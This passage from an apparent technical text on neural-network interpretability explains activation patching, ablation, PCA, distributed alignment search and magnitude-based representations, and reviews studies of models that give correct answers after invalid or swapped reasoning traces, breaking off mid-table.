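recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses the same formula under the name normalized logit difference.

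The same patch looks stronger when measured in probabilities. If the two answers share all the probability, the clean answer gets 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% in the patched run, a recovery of 0.93. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the scores, because probability exaggerates changes near a threshold and hides them elsewhere.

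The researcher looks for the running total by patching the hidden state at position 49, where both inputs have the same token. If the state holds only that token, swapping it changes nothing and the recovery is near 0. If it holds a total that the last position uses, the recovery is near 1 at some layer. The patch can therefore distinguish two networks with identical prediction scores.

Researchers often don't know which layer and position to test, so they repeat the third step for all of them and plot the recoveries as a grid. Only position 12 can restore the answer before the first layer, and only position 50 can after the last. The cells in between show how the information about the twelfth token moved from one position to the other.

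Patching finds only information that affects the output. The earlier network that computes the sum but spreads its probability evenly has a logit difference of 0 in both runs, so the formula divides zero by zero. Patching can explain how a network gives the right answer while missing its other targets, but it can't by itself reveal an answer that the network never gives.

### Restoring, removing and blocking

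Researchers use several related interventions, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Intervention | What a large effect establishes |
|---|---|
| Copy a clean state into the corrupted run | The state is enough to restore the answer |
| Copy a corrupted state into the clean run | The network needs the clean information in that state |
| Ablation: replace a state with zeros, an average or noise | The network needs something in that state |
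| Block attention from one position to another | The network needs something that passes directly between them |

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a hidden state in a corrupted run is not equivalent to corrupting one in a clean run. If two positions each hold a copy of the running total and either copy is enough, restoring one copy repairs the answer, but corrupting one does no damage. If the network instead needs a different number from each position, corrupting either number ruins the answer, but restoring only one when both are corrupt doesn't repair it.

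Ablation can also worsen a network's output for reasons unrelated to the removed information, because a hidden state of all zeros may never occur in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching rather than ablation in most situations.

Blocking attention stops a position from directly using another position's hidden state, without changing that state. Researchers set the attention score for that pair of positions to a large negative number, which makes the attention weight zero. Doing this at different layers shows where the transfer happens but not what is transferred, and the information may still arrive through a third position.

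### Two ways to track permutations

Patching can also distinguish algorithms that produce the same outputs. Li and colleagues trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give their order after each one. The models predicted these targets almost perfectly for sequences up to about the training length, and the question was how they computed them.

The clean and corrupted inputs differed only in the first rearrangement. The researchers patched a prefix (every position from the first up to a chosen one) at a single layer, rather than patching one position. The shortest prefix that restores the clean answer shows how far the information about the first rearrangement has travelled by that layer.

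A network could apply the rearrangements one at a time, which would move this information forward by one position per layer. Or it could combine neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, because a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). For eight rearrangements, idealised versions of the two algorithms would need these prefixes:

| After layer | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 1 position | 1 position |
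| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

For 100 rearrangements, pairing needs about seven layers, while working one at a time needs nearly a hundred.

None of the models showed the one-at-a-time pattern. In some, the necessary prefix grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from pairing. The others showed the same growth, but also had a region in the middle layers where patching a prefix recovered only part of the answer.

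Li and colleagues traced this region to parity. A rearrangement is even or odd according to the number of two-object swaps it takes. The parity of the final order depends only on how many rearrangements were odd, so a network can compute it in a few layers without tracking their sequence. The models with the extra region seem to compute parity first and then find the rest of the answer by pairing.

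To check this, the researchers separated the input pairs by whether the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity. The pairing models showed the exponential curve in both groups, but the parity models showed it only when the parities matched. When they differed, restoring part of the sequence after about layers 3 to 5 left the parity models with an answer of the wrong parity. By then, the last position had taken in the corrupted parity.

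The probing results matched the patching results. Probes could read parity from early layers in the parity models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the pairing models. The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned, and the pairing models generally handled longer sequences better. Li and colleagues treat these probing and patching patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for a given algorithm, since a different one could produce the same patterns.

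In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) later found partial solutions of this kind that go beyond parity. They trained a small transformer on the twelve even permutations of four objects. Late in the sequence, it gave the exact permutation only 24.98% of the time, but its answer fell in the correct set of four permutations 99.96% of the time. It therefore tracked part of the state almost perfectly despite its low accuracy. The network does not seem to have held the rest of the state, because linear probes barely did better than chance at telling the four members of a set apart.

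### Task identity spread over many positions

Probing and patching can also give completely conflicting results. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one of eight simple tasks, such as capitalising or repeating a word, and then a new input. The model was at least 96% accurate on every task.

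From layer 4 upwards, a classifier could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the hidden state at the last token of the examples. Cheng and Zhang then replaced that state with the average state from prompts for a different task. If the state had determined the task, the model should have switched to the other one, but it never did at any of the 28 layers. The model didn't need the state either, since its accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced the state with zeros or noise at layer 14.

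Replacing the states at all the example positions together at layer 8 made the model capitalise the word instead of repeating it in 96% of 50 trials (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Replacing only the states at the examples' outputs gave 94%, and replacing only those at their inputs gave 0%. Nearly all the output states had to change. Across three pairs of tasks, replacing the states at ten of the roughly 19 output positions switched the task in 10% of trials, while replacing all of them did so in 90%. If only one example changes, the other four still demonstrate the original task, and the model seems to follow them.

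The position of the new input behaved differently. Adding noise to the hidden state there in the first half of the network reduced accuracy by 53% to 100%, so accuracy depended on that state. But replacing it with a state from another task never made the model switch to that task.

The probe may have reached its perfect score from the token alone, because it read the end of an example's output, where a capitalised word, a digit and a single letter are easy to tell apart. The successful patches may have transferred something narrower than the task. Only 7 of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks reached 50% transfer, and transfer failed between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the positions hold templates for the output format rather than an abstract task. Most of the pairs had only ten trials, and the largest of the four models they tested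 has 3 billion parameters.

### Decodable quantities in base-digit extraction

As in Dai and Fan's counting task, a network can use a position without using what a probe reads there. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

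where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient 255/16 rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

The formula suggests that a network might first compute the power Bᴰ, then divide, round down and take the remainder. At the token for D, linear probes could read the power with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. Linear regressions on N, B and D reached only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient. In some cases, though, the probes did nearly as well on networks with random, untrained parameters, so these results are weaker evidence for the staged calculation than they seem.

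Darade and Thorat then blocked attention from the output positions to the D token. Accuracy was 99.75% when they blocked it in layers 4 to 9, 91% in layers 2 to 9, and 35% in layers 1 to 9. The outputs therefore depended mainly on information that attention carried from this token in the early layers.

The researchers patched the connection between the D token and the output positions to find out what the output positions read. For those positions only, they replaced the keys and values at the D token, the vectors attention uses to select and copy information, with those from another prompt. If this connection carried the quotient, changing N, B or D in the other prompt should have changed the answer.

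| The other prompt differs in | Original answer | Other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions used only the value of D from this token, although the quotient was also readable there. A search for a small sufficient set of attention connections was consistent with this. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, the networks still reached 93.4% accuracy, and N, B and D mostly travelled to the output positions separately. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three values, so the networks may still divide there.

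The training data may explain why the networks didn't use the quotient at the D token. The data contained N, B and D in all six orders. When D comes first, its hidden state can't depend on N or B, so a network that relied on the quotient there would fail. The researchers suggest that the quotient appears at the D token because the network uses the same parameters at every position, which would make it a case of circuit sharing.

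### Where patching goes wrong

The in-context learning result shows why a failed patch at one position is weak evidence that the information is unused. The network may hold copies elsewhere or combine many positions. Patching several positions together can reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The same problem arises when intervening on chosen directions within a hidden state. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends trying several directions together when one has no effect at the layer where a probe works best. In BAGEL, one of the models it examines, even several directions together had no selective effect.

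A successful patch can mislead too. It combines a state from one input with surrounding states from another, and the network might never produce that combination on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push hidden states outside their natural distribution. Such states can activate circuits that stay inactive on normal inputs, so the output may change as predicted for the wrong reason. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models, describes a check that compares each patched state with states from ordinary runs. The check treats the result as suspect if the patched state is far from the ordinary ones and has a sizeable effect.

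The choice of input pair determines what a patch can find. *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues' benchmark for such methods, includes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the corrupted sentence swaps the roles of Mary and John, patching finds the information about which of the two received the apple. If it replaces Mary with a random name, patching finds what favours Mary over someone who isn't in the sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different corruptions and output measures could lead to different conclusions about the same model. They recommend replacing tokens with similar ones rather than adding noise, partly because noise may make the model behave abnormally.

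Each method fails in its own way, so agreement between them is more convincing than any single result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes the case as strongest when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

### From positions to circuits

A grid of recoveries shows where information is at each layer, but explaining a computation also requires the connections between those places. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. Automatic methods search for one by scoring every connection. Patching them one by one takes too many runs in a large model, so many methods estimate the effect of patching the connection from component u to component v with a gradient:

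effect ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂v

Here zᵤ and z*ᵤ are the outputs of u on the two inputs, M is the output measure, and the derivative is with respect to the input of v.

Many of these methods then add up each connection's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show that this can hide the most important connections. Scores of 100 at one position and −100 at another add up to zero, and a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In their test of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while changing only the sample of sentences changed 3.9%.

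Their own method scores each connection separately at each position, including the attention connections between positions. To combine prompts of different lengths, it groups tokens into labelled spans such as "subject", which must come in the same order in every prompt. On three tasks, its circuits reproduced the model's predictions with far fewer connections than circuits found without distinguishing positions. Separate scores matter for networks that store intermediate results at positions with unrelated targets, because a connection that is essential at one position may be useless at the next.

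*MIB* tests how well such methods work, using the same input pairs for all of them. It measures a circuit's faithfulness with a formula much like the one for recovery:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full network) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference, and "empty" means the network with every component ablated. The benchmark evaluates circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so a method can't do well just by choosing a convenient size. One of its scores is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. On the Mary-and-John task, patching each connection directly scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, where random circuits scored 0.72. A gradient-based method scored 0.03 in both. Mueller and colleagues suggest that direct patching may have suffered because its cost forced them to use fewer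 examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss how they act together.

A separate part of *MIB* tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a hidden state. It excludes every example the model answers wrongly, so it doesn't measure how well these methods find a correct answer inside a network that fails to give it. Results varied widely between variables. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, no method predicted the effect of a swap more than 66% of the time, and in Gemma 2 2B the results were no better than chance.

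On multiple-choice science questions, the researchers tried to copy the model's representation of the correct answer's position in the list from one prompt to another, without also copying the answer letter. Swapping the whole hidden state in Gemma 2 2B gave the predicted output 43% of the time on average across layers, and 74% at the best layer. The whole state contains both the position and the letter, so the swap often moved them together. A method that swapped only the directions it had learned to select reached 76% on average and 88% at the best layer.

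## Finding the directions that carry the information

A hidden state can hold two quantities at once, such as an answer's letter and its place in a list. To separate them, researchers look for a subspace, which is a small set of directions in the hidden state taken together. Some methods for finding one use only the hidden states. Others also use the network's output, which makes them more powerful but more likely to give misleading results.

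### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most.

1. Collect the hidden states at one layer for many inputs, and subtract their average h̄ from each.
2. Find the direction along which the centred states have the greatest variance. This is the first principal component, v₁. The second, v₂, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to v₁, and so on.
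3. Project each state h onto the first two or three components, which gives it the coordinates v₁·(h − h̄), v₂·(h − h̄) and so on, and plot the results.
4. Colour each point by a task variable, such as the correct answer.

If the colours separate, those few directions contain information about the variable. PCA can't fit the labels as a probe can, because the variable comes in only at the last step.

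PCA also doesn't take the network's output into account, so the component with the most variance may have little effect on that output. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 10 or −10 depending on the topic of the text, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the answer. The variances are 100 and 1, so the first component accounts for 99% of the total. If the output layer depends only on the second coordinate, changing the first doesn't affect the output.

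Real networks can come close to this. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared the hidden states just before the output layer for pairs of inputs with different answers. In tasks with two possible answers, they measured the angle between the average change in the state and the direction the output layer uses to tell the answers apart. The median angle was 79.7°, nearly a right angle. At that angle, about 3% of the change's squared length lies along the output layer's direction.

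### Separating position from content

Something as simple as a token's position can dominate a PCA plot. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate it out by averaging. They run a model on many texts of equal length and write the hidden state at position t of text c as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average of all the states at that layer. The position mean pos(t) is the average over texts at position t, minus μ. The context mean ctx(c) is the average over the positions of text c, minus μ. The remainder, resid(c, t), is whatever is left. With two texts, two positions and two dimensions, the result might look like this:

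| Text and position | Hidden state | μ | pos | ctx | resid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −1) |
| A, 2 | (4, 5) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| B, 1 | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, 1) |
| B, 2 | (4, −1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |

The means for each position lie along the first coordinate and the means for each context lie along the second, so subtracting pos(t) removes the average effect of position without changing the content.

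Song and Zhong found roughly this arrangement in trained models. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between position means and context means averaged about 0.05 on web text, below their random baseline of about 0.1. The position means occupied about 11 dimensions and followed a smooth, often spiral curve, similar to the one along which one language model represents the number of characters in a line. The context means clustered by topic.

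Models differ widely in how much of the variation in their hidden states comes from position. Song and Zhong divided the largest spread of the position means in any one direction by the largest spread of the hidden states. Averaged over layers, this ratio was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2 on the same web text. A PCA of GPT-2's states over all positions would therefore often show mainly position, unlike the same plot for Llama 2. The two kinds of mean were also less cleanly separated in Llama 2, with a similarity of 0.19.

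The decomposition also helps explain attention. An attention score compares two hidden states, so if each state is the sum of a position part and a content part, the score splits into four terms. The position-position term accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens in some heads, and the content-content term accounts for attention to identical tokens in others.

The decomposition is less useful for a quantity that changes within each sequence. In the fifty-token sum, a running total modulo 1,000 is equally likely to take any value at every position, so it averages out across sequences and doesn't appear in pos(t). It also mostly averages out across the positions of one sequence, so nearly all of it ends up in the remainder, along with the identity of the current token.

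### Swapping only the chosen directions

To test whether a network uses a subspace, researchers patch only the coordinates within it. Let the columns of a matrix P be unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the subspace. The edited state is then

h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, so the edited state has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and the base's coordinates outside it. If the subspace carries the variable, the output should change to match the source's value. The complementary test replaces everything outside the subspace with values from other inputs, and the output should stay the same.

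Two researchers reported the complementary test in a forum post on their solution to a public interpretability challenge. The network was a one-layer transformer that read two numbers from 0 to 112 and a fixed third token, then had to output one of two labels. It chose the right label for 98.6% of all inputs. When the researchers applied PCA to its 128-dimensional hidden states after the attention step, the first two components separated the labels clearly. The network seemed to output the second label when the state passed a threshold along each of two directions in that plane.

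They then replaced the coordinates along the other 126 components with those from randomly chosen inputs. About 97% of the network's labels stayed the same, or 99% if they left a third component unchanged too. When they also shuffled the values within the plane in every way their explanation allowed, 94% stayed the same. Two of the 128 dimensions therefore held nearly all the information that determined the label.

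This was a favourable case for PCA, because the network had one task and the token at the position the researchers examined was always the same, so little else could vary. Even so, the thresholds no longer predicted the labels when the researchers added long random vectors to the hidden states. The analysis also didn't reveal the rule behind the labels, and the researchers concluded that the network had mostly memorised the pattern instead of learning the rule.

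### Position clusters that appear within one layer

Repeating PCA at every layer can show where a network forms a variable. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave language models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added a concept vector to the hidden state at one of them. The model had to name that token, or answer "none" if it detected no change. The text was the same in every run, so the model could find the answer only from its hidden states. Qwen3-4B named the right token in 54% of runs with an added vector, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. Random guessing among the ten would give 10%.

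For each layer, the researchers applied PCA to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and coloured the points by which token they had altered. In all three models, the ten colours largely overlapped at one layer and formed ten separate clusters at the next. This happened at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. The change was less abrupt than it looks in the plots. Averaging each point over 30 prompts removed much of the noise, and a clustering algorithm could already identify the altered token's position better than chance one layer earlier.

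Zou and colleagues traced the clusters to one or two attention heads in that layer. The outputs of these heads formed clusters in their own PCA plots, while those of the other heads in the layer mostly overlapped. To test whether the models used these heads, the researchers altered one token's hidden state but forced the heads to attend to the token just after a different candidate. Qwen, Llama and Gemma then named that other candidate in 63%, 70% and 36% of trials, and the altered candidate in 2%, 4% and 28%. This is good causal evidence that the models used these heads, though it is weaker for Gemma. The experiment doesn't directly test the principal components in the plots, because the researchers never swapped those coordinates alone.

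Zou and colleagues also created a situation in which the models had the location available but often didn't report it. Another 32 heads, in earlier layers, influence whether the model names any position. The researchers set the outputs of these heads to their values from a run with no added vector, and gave the position heads their outputs from a run with an added vector. The models then answered "none" in 76%, 54% and 74% of trials, up from 38%, 25% and 24%.

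### Distributed alignment search

PCA is unlikely to find a variable that causes little variation in the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for the subspace where swapping in activations from another input has the right effect on the output.

1. Build pairs of base and source inputs, and work out what the network should answer for the base if one variable had its value from the source.
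2. Choose a rotation R of the hidden state, at random to begin with, and mark some of the rotated coordinates for swapping.
3. Swap the marked coordinates, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the expected answer. The network's own parameters stay fixed.
5. Test the final R on new pairs.

The edited state is

h′ = Rᵀ(m ⊙ Rh_source + (1 − m) ⊙ Rh_base)

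where m has a one for each marked coordinate and a zero for the others, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This is the same subspace swap as before, with learned directions in place of chosen ones.

Because DAS trains on the output, it can find directions that PCA would rank last. It can also find directions that produce the right answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

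### How the training objective inflates the effect

On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole hidden state. This is odd, because the whole state includes the subspace that DAS swaps. Tanyel and Ayvaz show how it can happen.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state. To a first approximation, swapping the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, and swapping only the part along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). If researchers split the state into perpendicular parts, then under this approximation the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

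Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), and let d lie halfway between their directions.

| What is swapped | Movement of the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along d | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The swap along d has the larger effect because it moves the state along the second coordinate, where the two inputs don't differ. If w is (0, 1), swapping the whole state doesn't change the output, but swapping along the direction halfway between the two axes changes it by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this as an illusion, in which a direction combines a part that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but is constant across inputs.

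The possible excess grows with the angle θ between Δ and w. If all pairs share one direction w, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At the median angle of 79.7°, this comes to about 3.3. DAS tends towards this maximum because it usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. They first used the state just before the output layer, where swapping the whole state is equivalent to replacing the entire input. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error aimed at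 the whole-state effect. The result was typically within 3% of that target, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

Earlier in the network, swapping the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites across six small models. In one movie review, swapping the whole state at the word "cherished" in a middle layer gave 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while swapping the DAS direction gave 86%. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed nearly all of the difference. Swapping the DAS direction had made the last position attend more to that word, which swapping the whole state does not do. At about 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect where swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, but most of these DAS effects were small.

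Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend always measuring the whole-state effect at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence. If only the learned direction has an effect, they advise against treating that effect as evidence that the network uses the site. This matters most when a network gives wrong answers. A learned direction that corrects the answer may be using a pathway the network doesn't otherwise use, so its success doesn't show that the network had computed the right answer.

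An inflated effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues judged one of their own learned directions faithful to the model's computation, and it too had a larger effect than the whole state. Wu and colleagues argued in a reply that even the effects Makelov and colleagues called illusory can be meaningful. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state doesn't settle the dispute, because it measures the size of the effect, not whether the direction represents the intended variable.

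### Controls for subspace edits

A subspace edit can also appear to succeed because the test is too easy. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied networks that predict the motion of two colliding objects from a 192-dimensional hidden state. They wanted to change one object's velocity by editing the hidden state once, then let the network predict the next 12 steps without new observations. A simulator supplied the correct trajectories.

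The researchers first checked that adding the entire difference between the edited and unedited hidden states gave the right trajectories. They then found the main directions of 1,024 such differences and fitted a formula that turns a requested velocity change into an edit along those directions. Four was the smallest number of directions they tried that met the criteria they had set in advance. The method then succeeded on two of three newly trained networks. They also compared it with several edits that should fail.

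| Control | What its failure rules out |
|---|---|
| No edit | The network would pass the test anyway |
| A random edit of the same length | Any disturbance of that size would do |
| An edit for the wrong object | The edit isn't specific to its target |
| An edit for the wrong time | The edit would work at any moment |

For velocity, the controls failed as they should, and the random edit succeeded in none of the three new networks. When Liu and Chen tried to edit an object's position instead, the intended edit passed the basic accuracy test in all three networks they used, but so did the random edit and making no edit. Without the controls, the position edit would have looked like a complete success. They conclude only that this test can't show that the edit worked, not that the hidden state lacks position information.

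In linear approximations of the network's dynamics, less than 3% of the edit's influence remained in the four-dimensional subspace after one step, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. The velocity result therefore doesn't mean that the network tracks the objects in four dimensions, even though the subspace is a good place to make an edit.

### Information stored in magnitude

PCA, DAS and linear probes all look for directions, but a network can also distinguish items by the size of a vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small gated recurrent networks doing this in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. These networks must hold the whole sequence in one state. They read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, with no prediction targets during reading, and then had to repeat them in order. The smallest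 network, with 48 hidden dimensions, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and the one with 64 repeated 97%.

The researchers first used DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. This worked in the largest networks but failed completely in the smallest. Looking for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens helped only in the medium-sized ones. DAS did succeed on equally small networks that had not received their own previous outputs as input, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

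The small networks turned out to use the same directions for a token wherever it occurred, and to encode its position by scale. Suppose the vectors for three tokens are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 0), and the scales for the three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, c then gives

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (0.99, 0.1)

The largest part points towards a, so the network outputs a. Subtracting a leaves (−0.01, 0.1), which points mostly towards b. Subtracting 0.1 × b then leaves (−0.01, 0), which points towards c. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. Swapping the first coordinate would change the first and third tokens together, so no linear subspace holds just one position.

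To test this explanation, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. They then replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

| Hidden dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
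| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled token vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row is strong evidence for the small networks, because nothing else worked on them. It is weaker evidence for the large ones, where separate subspaces worked as well or better. Csordás and colleagues think the scaled edit works on the large networks because it can imitate how they store tokens one after another in separate dimensions.

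Probes could easily have missed the information too. In the networks with 64 dimensions, neither a linear probe nor a small nonlinear network could read out the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed each token before reading the next was 98% accurate.

So far, the evidence for such codes comes from small recurrent networks and a task that only requires the tokens in order, which suits peeling. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could also learn such codes but did not test this.

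## Correct answers after wrong or meaningless written steps

Many language models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, before they answer. If training includes such steps, the model has targets for both the steps and the answer, and researchers can score the two separately. A model that gives right answers after wrong steps solves the task while missing its targets for the steps. If the steps are entirely wrong, their content can't supply the answer. The information needed for the answer might still be in the hidden states at those positions, or the model might work out the answer directly from the question.

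### Search traces on mazes

Steps in ordinary language are hard to mark as right or wrong, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on steps that a program can check. Each problem is a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, and the answer is a plan, a list of moves from the start to the goal. The steps come from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n it reaches, A* adds g(n), the number of moves from the start, to h(n), an estimate of the moves still needed. Here h(n) is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* always explores the cell with the lowest total next.

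The trace has a "create" entry for each cell that A* adds to its list of cells to explore, and a "close" entry for each cell it takes off the list. Each entry gives the cell's coordinates, then g and h. In a straight corridor from (1, 1) to (1, 3), the trace would be

create 1 1 c0 c2, close 1 1 c0 c2, create 1 2 c1 c1, close 1 2 c1 c1, create 1 3 c2 c0, close 1 3 c2 c0

*Beyond A* (2024) designed the format so that each token of the trace follows from the maze and the earlier tokens. A good enough model could therefore predict every target exactly.

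Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes without loops, each with its trace and plan. A program replayed each trace the model wrote and marked it invalid if any operation was illegal, such as entering a wall, or if the trace led to a different plan from the one the model gave. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, 79.9% of the plans were correct, and 97.7% of those followed a valid trace.

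The gap was larger on harder mazes. The researchers trained another model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. Of its plans, 16.2% were right, and 51.8% of those came after a valid trace.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single mistake invalidates the whole trace. Each operation takes five tokens, so a trace of 4,250 tokens has 850 operations. If mistakes occurred independently, a mistake in about one of every 1,300 operations would reduce the share of valid traces to 52%. The invalid traces that preceded correct plans may therefore have been almost entirely correct.

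### Traces from the wrong maze

In a second experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues ruled out nearly correct traces by shuffling the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its own correct plan but came with the trace of a different maze. They also trained a model on plans alone, and repeated the comparison of correct and swapped traces on mazes with randomly placed walls. The last column of the table shows results on cave-like mazes carved by a random walk, a type that was not in any model's training data.

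| Training mazes | Training traces | Right plans, same kind of maze | Valid traces among these | Right plans, caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces solved at least as many mazes as those trained on correct ones, although none of their correct plans followed a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct plans produced more of them, but did not increase the share that followed valid traces. For mazes without loops, the model trained on swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% correct plans, still without valid traces. For random-wall mazes, the model trained on correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while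 the share of its correct plans that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

A swapped trace resembles the random tokens in the fifty-token sum because the maze in the prompt doesn't determine it, but it is still partly predictable. Its format is fixed, g rises by one with each move, and h becomes predictable once the other maze's goal can be inferred from the trace. A model's next-token accuracy on swapped traces is therefore probably well above zero, even though the traces are useless as solutions to the maze in the prompt.

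In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces worked less well than training on either kind alone. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper by the same group, describes the same result. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Training on a mixture may work less well because the model learns to derive its plans from its traces, and then fails whenever it writes a trace for a maze other than the one it was given.

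The advantage of swapped traces on unfamiliar mazes doesn't extend to school mathematics. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on swapped solutions answered 82% of problems like those in its training data, even though every solution it wrote belonged to another problem. But models trained on correct solutions did far better than this model on problems that needed more steps than those in training. On problems with 15 operations, a model whose training solutions had 30% of their sentences shuffled scored 75%, against 25% for a model trained without written solutions.

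### Step accuracy in program execution

In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each step of a trace separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole trace. They took short Python functions from a standard benchmark and inserted about three print statements into each. Models with 7 billion parameters had to predict each printed value and then the function's output. A Python interpreter supplied the correct values.

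| Model | Printed values right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 51.2% | 75.2% |
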